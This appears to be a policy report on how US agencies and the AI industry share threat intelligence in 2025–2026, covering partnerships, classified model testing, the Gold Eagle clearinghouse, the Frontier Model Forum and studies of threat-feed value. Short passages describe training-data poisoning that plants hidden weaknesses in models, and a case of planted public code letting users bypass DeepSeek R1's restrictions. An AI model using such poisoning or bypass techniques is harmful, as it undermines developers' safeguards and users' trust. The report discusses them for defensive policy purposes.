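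Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should adopt the new algorithms quickly anyway. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*, a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by the time the laboratories and the government coordinated their statements on 5 December. In an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

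Anthropic gave its lattice results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later, because nobody could use them against a real system. It has withheld details of its other discovery, weaknesses in current cryptography that somebody might one day exploit. CSET had suggested that the government might want to keep frontier models' abilities unclear for a while so that policymakers could prepare, but warned that too much secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding.

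Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, apparently before the NSA knew about them, which is awkward for an agency that hopes to reward AI developers with secrets. Outsiders can't check whether the NSA already knew, but Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which suggests it didn't. A holdout with an equally strong model might find the weaknesses too. A smaller developer without such a model could not have found them and had to rely on whatever the government and the large laboratories chose to release.

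### Warnings that engineers may not hear

The rule against sharing secrets with engineers who lack clearances is a particular problem for AI companies, whose staff come from many countries. Hersman largely acknowledges this problem. She expects clearances to remain slow to obtain and limited to a small group of US citizens, and she thinks spreading sensitive information widely inside the companies is neither realistic nor appropriate.

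She proposes a core of experts with clearances, whom the government would supplement with one-time read-ons that give a particular person access to a particular secret on a single occasion. Other staff would receive the less sensitive parts through tear lines. She also recommends time-driven downgrading, which lowers a report's classification after a set period.

The encryption warning shows that people can sometimes carry out an order without knowing the reason for it. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the company had received a briefing on an important matter and that he couldn't yet give all the details. Cloudflare's engineers can still replace an old algorithm with a new one, because the new standards are public and the work is the same whatever prompted it. A member's security chief could likewise require two-person control over the model weights starting Monday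 without saying why.

This doesn't work when the instruction contains the secret. An engineer can't search for a network address without seeing it. In the invented case, the two addresses that appear only in the hackers' messages would be almost useless to a company with unclassified search tools and no cleared staff. CISA closed its service for classified indicators in 2023, which also suggests that such indicators are of limited use to these companies. Investigating a break-in without revealing the secret is just as difficult, because the people reading the records need to know what the intruders do.

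Orders given without reasons also become less effective with repetition. Engineers who have to give up a convenient tool without knowing why may do it slowly or find a way around the ban. A respected security chief can ask for that kind of trust a few times a year, but probably not every week. Secret warnings are therefore better suited to a few expensive decisions by directors than to daily defence.

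Downgrading a warning would let more staff use it, but would also bring it closer to publication. A government that wanted to preserve the members' advantage could make the report unclassified but label it for the members' organisations only. Their engineers could then read it, while the holdout's could not. This would last only as long as the agency was willing to leave everyone else unwarned and nobody passed the report on.

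## Who receives what under the arrangements of 2025 and 2026?

Since March 2025, the American government and the AI industry have set up several channels through which agencies can brief AI developers in private, and researchers have proposed more. The channels differ in who may join, what members contribute, what they receive, and how much of what they receive also reaches outsiders.

### Partnerships under the June 2026 memorandum

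President Trump made the broadest offer on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum is about speeding up the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, but section 4(c) gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to help secure America's most advanced AI, including against distillation attacks. The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center, which also led the 2024 guidance.

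The White House lists six kinds of support that a partnership may include:

- threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which a friendly team attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- joint research on security problems that companies can't tackle alone
- better physical and digital security for data centres
- technical support like the support that defence contractors get

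Agencies can offer a partner all six or only one. The memorandum creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company that officials turned away couldn't use it to demand entry.

Threat intelligence is the only benefit that is purely information, so publishing it could end the partners' advantage. Publication can't replace help with vetting. If an agency helps a partner check a job applicant and finds ties to a foreign intelligence service, the partner rejects the applicant. No later publication gives a holdout developer the same protection, and the applicant may well apply there next.

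A red team's report describes the weak points of the company the team attacked, so it is of little use to anyone else. The benefits of joint research are only partly exclusive. Agencies could publish a new way of protecting model weights, but the engineers who helped develop it would still be better at installing it.

Technical support could use secret intelligence without revealing it. For example, the NSA might run a filter that stops partners' computers from connecting to malicious addresses, without disclosing the list. The filter would be close to a textbook club good, and it wouldn't require engineers with clearances. But CISA closed a similar service in 2023, which suggests the filter might add little to what companies can already buy.

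The memorandum doesn't specify what partners have to give in return, but joining exposes a good deal of their confidential information, because an agency can't attack a company's systems or vet its staff without seeing it.

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. There seems to be no public account of which companies became partners or what they have received. The next day Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and one of the officials responsible for the partnerships. Its task, as quoted by Geller, is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society groups. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds consumers and religious organisations to the list. This range of contacts makes the task force look more like a coordinating office than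 an exclusive channel for secret briefings.

The NSA and the largest laboratories have a private channel, which may or may not be part of the partnerships. According to VandeHei, the laboratories used it to report their progress on encryption, and this was kept secret for months. In that case, though, the most valuable information went from the companies to the government.

### What happens when the government ends a contract

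The one condition that the June memorandum sets on companies' conduct concerns government contracts. Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to switch off, degrade or substantially change an AI system that American forces depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the rule as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Many see the rule as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with an AI company.

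Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, and the White House names threat-intelligence sharing as one possible reason. A company could therefore lose its contracts in a dispute with the Pentagon and still exchange intelligence with the agencies. If the administration saw intelligence mainly as a reward for cooperation, it would probably have cut it off along with the contracts.

The wording does not specify which side would supply the intelligence. An agency might maintain the relationship because it needs the company's reports on hackers who misuse its models, and give little in return. A cautious developer could also lose its contracts under the rule if it restricts the use of its models for safety reasons. A safety agreement that rewarded caution would then conflict with the government's own purchasing rules.

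### Classified tests of hacking ability

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which started work on a clearinghouse for software flaws and a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking.

Under the order, the NSA's director decides, in consultation with other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer can also help choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier, and the only substantive difference was that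 the draft allowed 90 days.

Officials then share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", in the White House's words. A participant may therefore learn how its model performs on tests that it couldn't run itself. Public tests are becoming a poor substitute. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking ability, so CyBench can't show how much further the model's abilities go.

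The order does not reserve these assessments for participants. If a developer doesn't participate, the NSA could still test its model after release, as any customer could, and share the results with it. But the developer would lose the chance to hear about a problem before release, when it could fix the model quietly. The results describe the developer's own product, so they could help it decide which safeguards to add, but they wouldn't show who was trying to steal the weights.

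Outsiders learn very little about this arrangement. The threshold is classified, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials could widen or narrow the review without public notice. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, so a developer that has not joined may not know which of its competitors have.

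The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but the government may not have treated cooperation as voluntary. In June the administration forced Anthropic to take two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, offline over security worries, then relaxed the restriction weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, a developer that declines to join may still face NSA scrutiny, which would at least put it in regular contact with the agency best placed to warn it.

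### Gold Eagle and its patches

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July 2026. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. It is meant to handle the many software flaws that AI models now find. Without coordination, several companies might spend money finding the same flaw, and the software's maker might receive several reports of it among hundreds of others.

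AI developers, infrastructure operators and open-source software groups can join Gold Eagle voluntarily. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* notes that the government did not name the open-source and infrastructure partners. Participants report flaws, and the clearinghouse removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. Engineers from industry and government then decide which to fix first. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle discloses flaws through a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already uses to coordinate with software makers.

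The main product is a patch, which a holdout can install as soon as the software's maker releases it. A holdout should also hear about flaws in its own software.

Participants may still have an advantage before the patch comes out. The Record reported that, at the launch, a senior official told reporters that administrators were building a system to share information about flaws with stakeholders without leaks. If a participant learns on Monday of a flaw in its cloud software, it can isolate the affected machines that day, while a company that has not joined stays exposed until it hears of the flaw when the patch comes out on Friday.

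Advice on what to fix first could be more useful than the early notice. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, because AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them. A participant may get a short list of urgent patches, whereas an outsider has to sort through all the patches using CISA's public catalogue of exploited flaws. At the launch, the White House (2026) promised such prioritised information to "defenders across the Federal government and the private sector", which suggests that it wants the information to reach many readers.

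The White House also promised threat information but gave no details. A flaw report by itself shows an AI developer which vulnerability attackers could exploit, but not who those attackers might be.

Gold Eagle depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which could lapse again in December. The official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that contracts between the government and participants might replace some of its legal protections. If companies reported fewer flaws after a lapse, both participants and outsiders would get fewer patches.

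### The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange

The industry's own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, is more exclusive than Gold Eagle. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its March 2025 agreement covers threats, weaknesses in AI models such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and worrying capabilities such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that all six members are party to the agreement.

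The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, such as some questions about viruses. The Forum gives no figures and describes no attack that a shared warning stopped. This makes it hard to judge how much members tell each other about spies and hackers, as opposed to ways around a chatbot's restrictions.

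Outsiders get the guidance that the Forum chooses to publish. The Forum also intends to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and to develop tools that are too sensitive for general release. A developer that declines to join might therefore still get some of this material.

A developer can belong to the Forum without joining a government agreement. Such a holdout could still receive the other members' warnings, except any that came from government briefings whose terms forbid sharing them. The Forum also wants secure channels with governments, and if an agency used one to send indicators to all members, the holdout would receive them directly.

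A company outside the Forum can still take part in a government programme. Elon Musk's xAI is not one of the Forum's six members, but according to a news report that Meserole cites, it agreed in May 2026, along with Google and Microsoft, to let the Commerce Department review its models before release.

Companies could become less willing to share information if this kind of exchange were tied to a safety agreement. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished information sharing, which runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which usually runs from a company to an authority. It advised against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If a developer told its competitors about a break-in and thereby also admitted to breaking a safety agreement, its lawyers would advise it not to disclose the next one.

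### Proposals for an AI information-sharing centre

Banks, hospitals and power companies have long had information sharing and analysis centres, where organisations in one industry exchange warnings. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, which would share threat information across critical infrastructure sectors. Such a centre would serve users of AI more than developers. An electricity company wants to know whether attackers can manipulate the AI system it has bought. The system's developer also wants to know who is trying to steal the weights, which the electricity company is unlikely to know.

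Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a centre that would suit developers better. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up so that frontier developers and national security agencies could exchange threat intelligence. They are mainly concerned with attackers who secretly alter a model, for example by planting malicious material in its training data. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in models of very different sizes.

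A developer has little chance of finding 250 planted documents in a vast collection by checking samples, but a competitor that has already found them can tell it exactly what to delete. Developers often train on the same public material, so one company's discovery could protect the rest. An agency might add who planted the documents and where else that group has been active. There is a good security reason to include holdouts in this exchange, because their customers would also suffer from a corrupted model.

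Shortly before the June orders, IAPS proposed that the NSA's AI Security Center extend its existing partnerships with industry to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights. Section 4(c) of the memorandum ordered something very similar. IAPS also wanted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to become the government's hub for information on AI risks, with channels to industry at suitable levels of classification. It also proposed an exchange in which the main AI and cloud companies would detect and disrupt AI agents that hack. Hersman's proposed fusion centre would go further, with cleared staff working side by side.

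Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting institutions from scratch. He is not a neutral judge, since he runs one of those channels. But CISA's recent staff losses are another reason to doubt that the Department of Homeland Security could soon run a new centre well. His argument is weaker for developers outside the Forum, who have fewer trusted relationships to build on.

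### Is a safety agreement a condition of joining?

Neither the memorandum nor the executive order requires a company to join a safety agreement before it receives threat intelligence. Section 4(c) requires only that partners be willing, and Gold Eagle is voluntary. The memorandum was to have a classified annex, so there may be conditions the public can't see, but nothing published suggests that there are any.

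The testing arrangement in Executive Order 14409 comes closest to an exchange of safety for information. The developer submits its model for testing before release, which a safety agreement might also require, and may receive classified findings in return. But the test covers only hacking ability, and the order doesn't oblige the developer to act on the results. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* reports that it is unclear whether Congress will eventually require such a review for government purchases or export approvals. That requirement would give developers a strong reason to take part, but their reward would be access to markets rather than information.

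The Frontier Model Forum could introduce a safety condition more easily than the government. It is a private association whose mission is to advance the safety and security of frontier AI, so it would have reason to turn away a company that rejected its members' practices. But that would be the industry's decision, so a government couldn't count on it.

IAPS includes among its proposals both the NSA partnerships and voluntary commitments by AI companies to spend some of their computing power on safety research. It lists these separately and does not suggest that a company should have to make the commitments to get a partnership.

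### An American, a European and a Chinese outsider

A developer's nationality currently affects what it receives more than its attitude to safety agreements does. The table compares three developers that have stayed out of a hypothetical American safety agreement. The entries for government channels rest partly on inference, because officials have published few eligibility rules.

| Benefit | American holdout | European developer | Chinese developer |
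|---|---|---|---|
| Public guidance and advisories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published patches | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most of the same software |
| Threat intelligence under the memorandum | Possible, if it becomes a partner | Unlikely, except through its own government | No |
| Vetting, red-teaming and data-centre help | Possible, if it becomes a partner | Very limited, perhaps for sites in the United States | No |
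| Classified test results | Possible | Possible, but uncertain | Very unlikely |
| Early notice from Gold Eagle | Possible, if it takes part | Mainly for flaws in its own software | At most for flaws in its own software |
| The Forum's private exchange | Yes, if it is already a member | Perhaps through the planned trial | Very unlikely |

An American holdout, meaning a developer that refuses the safety agreement, can still use almost all of these arrangements. It can apply for a security partnership, and agencies would have their own reasons to accept. The memorandum is meant to protect America's most advanced AI, and a foreign intelligence service would gain as much from stealing a holdout's model weights as from stealing a member's. To exclude the holdout, the government would have to add a new condition to channels it designed to protect such companies.

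The European developer has a weaker claim to help from American agencies. Section 4(c) covers only American technology, though it does not require partners to be American companies. A European model in a data centre in Virginia might benefit from better protection of the building. The NSA seems unlikely to help vet engineers in Paris, which would require considerable cooperation from the French government.

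AI developers can also receive threat intelligence through European governments. The White House told the secretary of state to develop a strategy for sharing findings about threatening foreign AI with allies, and an allied government could pass some of these findings on to its own companies. Britain's NCSC heard about the encryption discovery from the Americans, though it may not have told any British developer the details. European agencies also help to write public guidance, such as the July 2026 guide on reporting software flaws. A developer's ownership can matter more than its location. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Google and took part in the Forum's exchange.

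American agencies have strong reasons not to share threat intelligence with the Chinese developer. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that one purpose of the memorandum is to protect AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation. The memorandum also makes foreign AI a priority for American intelligence collection. The agencies are therefore more likely to write classified reports about a leading Chinese developer than to share such reports with it.

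But it can read whatever the agencies publish, and some of this is more useful to it than to anyone else. The six Chinese companies named in the September advisory on distillation can learn from it which of their methods American investigators have noticed and which signs developers will now look for. Chinese developers also face some of the same attackers as American ones. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's restrictions. A public warning about poisoned code would help DeepSeek as much as it would help OpenAI.

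Publication narrows the gap between these three developers only where the benefit is information. An advisory published six months after a private briefing gives the European and Chinese companies most of the attackers' methods, but they never get the American partner's red-team exercise, vetted staff or better-protected data centre. The American holdout can still ask for all three, because no agency has yet made a safety agreement a condition of receiving them.

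## How much do closed sources add to open ones?

A private briefing gives a developer something extra only if it contains facts the developer couldn't have found elsewhere in time. Researchers have compared the threat intelligence that security firms sell with what anyone can download, and auditors have examined the American government's free feed, but none of them measured what classified intelligence adds. The closest to a direct test is a 2011 Pentagon pilot that used classified NSA data to protect defence contractors, and the public has only second-hand accounts of its results.

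### Two expensive subscriptions and four free lists

Security firms forbid customers from passing paid intelligence on to researchers. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) got around this in *A different cup of TI?* by placing a team member as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two market leaders. The intern analysed the data on site and shared only the totals with the rest of the team.

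The data included 420,173 indicators of compromise from 2013 to 2018. Both firms claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, so the researchers checked how many of the indicators for those groups appeared in both subscriptions. On average, the two subscriptions shared 2.8% of the network addresses, 4.0% of the website names and 2.5% of the file fingerprints. The largest overlap for any group was 21% of its addresses.

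Next, the researchers compared five months of paid indicators with one month of four large free lists. The free lists held almost 188,000 network addresses, of which at most 13 also appeared in the paid data. The researchers chose free lists that other lists often copy, so the comparison was more likely to overstate the overlap than to understate it.

The study found little sign that paying brings earlier warnings. When both firms listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average, and neither firm was always first. That result rests on only 44 indicators. Even fewer could be compared with the free lists, and the paid sources were not consistently earlier.

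A subscription from a market leader costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. A holdout developer that bought one would probably still lack most of the indicators in a government briefing, since even two firms that follow the same hackers list very different indicators. It would miss less of what is in written reports, because the firms' reports often draw on public work, and some even reproduce the tweets that first described an attack. Most firms also give away a few reports as marketing, without the indicators. Indicators, which go out of date fastest, therefore seem to be the most exclusive part of closed sources, and accounts of attackers' methods seem less exclusive.

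### Unique or patchy?

Low overlap between two sources may mean that each offers something valuable, or that each misses most of what is happening. Suppose hackers use 1,000 network addresses and two security firms each find 50 of them at random. The lists will probably have two or three addresses in common, or about 2.6% of all the addresses found, close to the overlap Bouwman and colleagues measured. Each firm can truthfully advertise its list as almost entirely exclusive even though it has missed 95% of the addresses.

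Now suppose the hackers use only 100 addresses and each firm finds a different half. The lists don't overlap, but a customer who buys both can block every address. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how many addresses the hackers used, which usually only the hackers know.

Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of suspicious network addresses in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, drawing on free lists, paid services and a private exchange run by Facebook. One kind of attack they studied was scanning, a crude method that tries large numbers of internet addresses in search of a weakly protected computer. They found that 73% of scanning addresses appeared in only one feed, and that the share was above 97% for four other kinds of attack.

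They then compared the scanning feeds with records from a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact unused addresses, so a computer that tries many of them is almost certainly scanning. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the feeds together contained less than 2% of them. The feeds contained only about 10% even of the scanners that tried at least 10,000 addresses in a day. Most feeds typically listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and the slowest took almost nine days.

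For scanning, low overlap mostly reflects patchy coverage. But scanning is noisy and indiscriminate, so it is a poor guide to a foreign intelligence service's attacks on a few chosen companies. A security firm may learn of such an attack only if the victim is a customer, whereas an agency that reads the hackers' messages might obtain their whole list of addresses. The agency's list would then be exclusive and nearly complete. None of the overlap studies can show how often agencies get such lists. The Salt Typhoon advisory is a reason not to assume they usually do, because the agencies admitted they often didn't know how the hackers had got in.

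Some of the most exclusive information belongs to the companies under attack. Li and colleagues also examined eight feeds of file fingerprints. The largest, from Facebook's exchange, contained 944,257 fingerprints, almost none of which appeared in the other seven. Li and colleagues suggest that Facebook and its partners may face attacks aimed specifically at them. The same is probably true of the largest AI developers, whose records may contain evidence that no agency has.

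Exclusive information can also be wrong. Some of the feeds included addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A company that automatically blocked everything on those feeds would have cut its staff off from ordinary websites.

### The Pentagon's test of NSA data

In May 2011 the Pentagon began a pilot programme with large defence contractors. ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, reports that 17 companies took part, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon. The NSA supplied classified signatures, which are patterns that identify malicious code. Internet carriers used the signatures to quarantine harmful emails before they reached the contractors, and redirected traffic heading for malicious sites.

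Officials were enthusiastic at first. In a speech that August, reported in Miles's *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, deputy defence secretary William Lynn said the pilot had revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. A document published by the privacy group EPIC quotes Lynn as saying that some people called the NSA's signatures a "special sauce".

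Later results were less impressive. ExecutiveGov, citing the Washington Post, reports that the pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity, only two of which (about 4%) were detected using NSA data that the companies didn't already have. Lynn may have been counting something different, such as individual emails, but neither account explains the gap.

The Pentagon commissioned an evaluation from Carnegie Mellon University and gave it to Congress without publishing it. According to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, a summary of the Post's story, the evaluators found that the early signatures were "stale when deployed" and in many cases didn't stop anything that the companies couldn't have blocked themselves. The evaluators thought the programme could particularly benefit companies with less mature defences. Defense Daily reports that the head of US Cyber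 Command admitted the early shortcomings but said that the government had since applied the lessons and that industry did benefit.

The pilot is the best public evidence on what secret intelligence adds for a company, but it involved only 52 cases and took place 15 years ago. It tested only signatures, so it can't show the value of a briefing about a spy on the staff or a planned attack. It also counts every case equally, so the two detections that depended on the NSA would count the same whether they stopped the theft of an aircraft design or a harmless nuisance.

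The contractors were probably among the best-informed companies in the country before the pilot began. The largest AI laboratories are similarly well informed, and might also find that they already had most of what an agency sent.

### The government's free feed

Auditors have criticized the free Automated Indicator Sharing service for years. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had attracted more participants in 2019 and 2020 but had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the auditors' conclusion that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

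The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of shared indicators fell by 93%, according to a 2024 inspector general's audit reported by The Record. The drop in indicators was largely due to one federal agency, which stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. The auditors also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

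The follow-up audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), counted 88 participants in 2023 and 105 in 2024. One security company accounted for most of the rebound in indicators in 2024 and supplied 89% of those in the collection open to all participants. It added more than four million indicators each to that collection and a separate federal one. The official total of about 10.3 million combines the collections, so it probably counts many indicators twice.

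The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. That is about the price of a cheap subscription from a leading security firm. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government, because some participants are sharing centres that can pass the indicators on to their own members.

These audits can't show how much secret intelligence is worth, because the service carries only unclassified material and the auditors did not separate the indicators that originated in classified programmes. They do show that a public source can be large without being useful. An unremarkable members' briefing might look impressive by comparison.

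According to the follow-up, CISA shared 2,315 indicators with a small number of infrastructure companies through its service for classified indicators in 2023, the service's last year. Automated Indicator Sharing added about 220 times as many to its public collection that year, but these counts don't measure how useful the indicators were.

A narrower exchange may add more than a general feed. During the pandemic, volunteers in the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition compiled a list of malicious websites. Bouwman and Le Pochat found in *Helping hands* that existing detection systems had already identified 58.4% of the websites on the list when the volunteers added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. An exchange devoted to attacks on AI developers might likewise find threats that general security services miss. That would favour a specialised government briefing, but equally a private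 exchange such as the Frontier Model Forum's.

### What recipients value

There seems to be no public survey of companies that have received classified threat briefings. The Homeland Security auditors asked 135 participants in the unclassified service for their views. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and they found the service useful.

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan whose organisations paid for threat intelligence. Half also received some from governments. All of them valued explanations of what a threat was and why it mattered. Only three mentioned price. Many were more worried about wasting their analysts' time, and one said a paid source had negative value because most of its alarms were false.

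An analyst at a bank said they ignored constant emails from a trusted group but took another source seriously because it wrote only twice a year. A government that held only a few classified briefings a year might get the same attention. But another interviewee wanted to know how an indicator had ended up on a list before relying on it, and an agency protecting its source often can't explain that.

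After an advanced hacking group attacked one bank, the bank tested its suppliers by asking four security firms what they knew about the group and comparing their answers with its own records. One firm knew nothing, and another was completely wrong. The bank repeated the exercise several times and kept the two firms that had been right. An AI developer could test an agency's briefings in the same way, but only on attacks it had already investigated, which are the ones it least needs the agency's help with.

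Some interviewees said they received warnings earlier from other companies in their industry than from the firms they paid, which counts in favour of channels such as the Frontier Model Forum.

### An invented year of warnings

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate a member's advantage, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose security agencies produce 100 warnings a year that would be useful to an AI developer. They publish 80 immediately and 15 after 60 days, and never publish the other five. Members of a safety agreement get every warning immediately. Each warning loses its value evenly over 300 days.

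The 80 warnings that come out immediately give members no advantage. With each of the 15 delayed ones, a member has 60 days of protection that the holdout lacks, or a fifth of the warning's useful life. Together these are worth as much as three full warnings. The member also has the five that never come out:

15 × 60/300 + 5 = 8

The member's advantage is therefore worth eight warnings, or 8% of the total.

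That calculation gives equal weight to a warning about a spy in the building and one about a flaw in an office printer. If each of the five secret warnings is instead worth ten ordinary ones, the year's warnings are worth 95 + 50 = 145. The member's advantage is then 3 + 50 = 53, or 37% of the total, even though the agencies still publish 95 of their 100 warnings.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Each percentage is a share of the total value of the warnings a member can use.

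| Change to the invented case | Advantage if all warnings are equal | Advantage if each secret warning is worth ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 37% |
| Publication of the 15 takes 180 days | 14% | 41% |
| Warnings are useful for only 30 days | 20% | 45% |
| Warnings are useful for three years | 6% | 35% |
| A member can act on only one of the five secret warnings | 4% | 12% |
| The holdout would receive two of the five anyway | 6% | 23% |

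A longer lead time helps members only until the delay exceeds the useful life of a warning. After that, the holdout gets nothing from the published version, so further delay makes no difference. With Salt Typhoon, about 14 months passed between the first private notices and the full advisory, which is longer than the 300 days assumed here. But a developer could still use much of that advisory when it came out, because it described methods as well as addresses.

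The assumption that a warning loses value evenly over time is also a simplification. If attackers do most of their damage in the first few weeks, early notice is worth more. If half of a warning's value fell in the first 60 days, the 15 delayed warnings would be worth as much to a member as 7.5 full ones instead of three, and the total advantage would rise from 8% to 12.5%.

When the secret warnings are the valuable ones, the ability to act on them matters more than the delay. If only one of the five reaches somebody who can use it, perhaps because the engineers have no clearances, the member's advantage falls from 37% to 12%. Speed matters too, because a company that needs a month to approve a change gains nothing from a network address that the hackers will abandon within a month, however early the agency sends it. The stale signatures in the Pentagon's pilot had much the same problem.

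The last row accounts for the official procedures under which American agencies should warn any likely victim. If two of the five secret warnings concern break-ins at the recipient's own offices, a holdout should receive equivalent warnings about break-ins at its own. These could be the most valuable warnings, and if so, the member's real advantage would be smaller than 23%.

### Counting warnings or judging their worth

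People who doubt that secret briefings make a good reward tend to point out that most warnings are eventually published, that only two of the 52 detections in the Pentagon's pilot depended on data the contractors lacked, and that CISA gave up on classified indicators. People who think the briefings are valuable have in mind the rare warning that prevents a disaster. They can accept all of this evidence and still disagree, because even if 95 of every 100 warnings are published, the other five could include one that prevents a disaster.

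A single secret warning can be worth more than all the ordinary ones combined, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an ordinary warning saves a developer $100,000 on average, so that 95 of them a year save $9.5 million. If the theft of its model weights would cost the developer $1 billion, a secret warning with a 1% chance of preventing the theft is worth $10 million. If the chance is only 0.01%, the warning is worth $100,000, the same as an ordinary one. No existing public evidence can settle which of these chances is closer to the truth.

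In the starting case, the member's advantage reaches half of the total value only if each secret warning is worth about 18 ordinary ones. That is plausible for a warning that names a spy, but hard to believe for another list of network addresses. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of secret the agencies would share.

A developer deciding whether to sign can't inspect the briefings first. Bouwman and colleagues found a similar problem among buyers of commercial intelligence, who relied largely on reputation and their analysts' feelings. They compare it to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay full price for a good one. A cautious developer might value each of five unseen secrets at much less than ten ordinary warnings, even if the agency knows each is worth more.

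### Free-riding and the supply of warnings

In the invented case, the number of warnings is fixed. In practice, agencies rely on companies to report attacks, and a company may prefer to free-ride by reading others' reports without writing its own.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing information on computer systems security*, modelled companies that each decide how much to spend on protection. When companies share what they learn, each can reach the same level of security for less money, and each cuts its spending. They may end up more or less secure, depending on how far the shared information makes up for the cuts. But each company would do better by taking the others' information and keeping its own private. If they all do this, nobody shares, so the economists conclude that sharing arrangements need some incentive to contribute.

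Automated Indicator Sharing fits this prediction fairly well, because one company supplies most of the public collection, although many participants may have had nothing unusual to report. Giving information only to those who supply some would be an incentive to share. The 2015 information-sharing law doesn't permit American agencies to demand indicators in exchange for indicators, but a private group such as the Frontier Model Forum could set that rule for its members.

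*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two companies that compete for the same customers. In the model, sharing information and investing in security reinforce each other, and the benefits are greater for larger companies and for those whose products are close substitutes. Both conditions apply to frontier AI developers, which are large and have many customers who could switch to another chatbot. The exchange between rivals in the Forum is at least consistent with the model.

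If Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn are right, members might treat government briefings partly as a substitute for their own security work, and a holdout that kept spending could catch up. Gal-Or and Ghose's model implies instead that the briefings would encourage members to spend more, which would widen their lead. Neither model includes an intelligence agency that supplies secrets of its own, and both were designed for ordinary commercial losses, which differ greatly from the theft of model weights by a foreign state.

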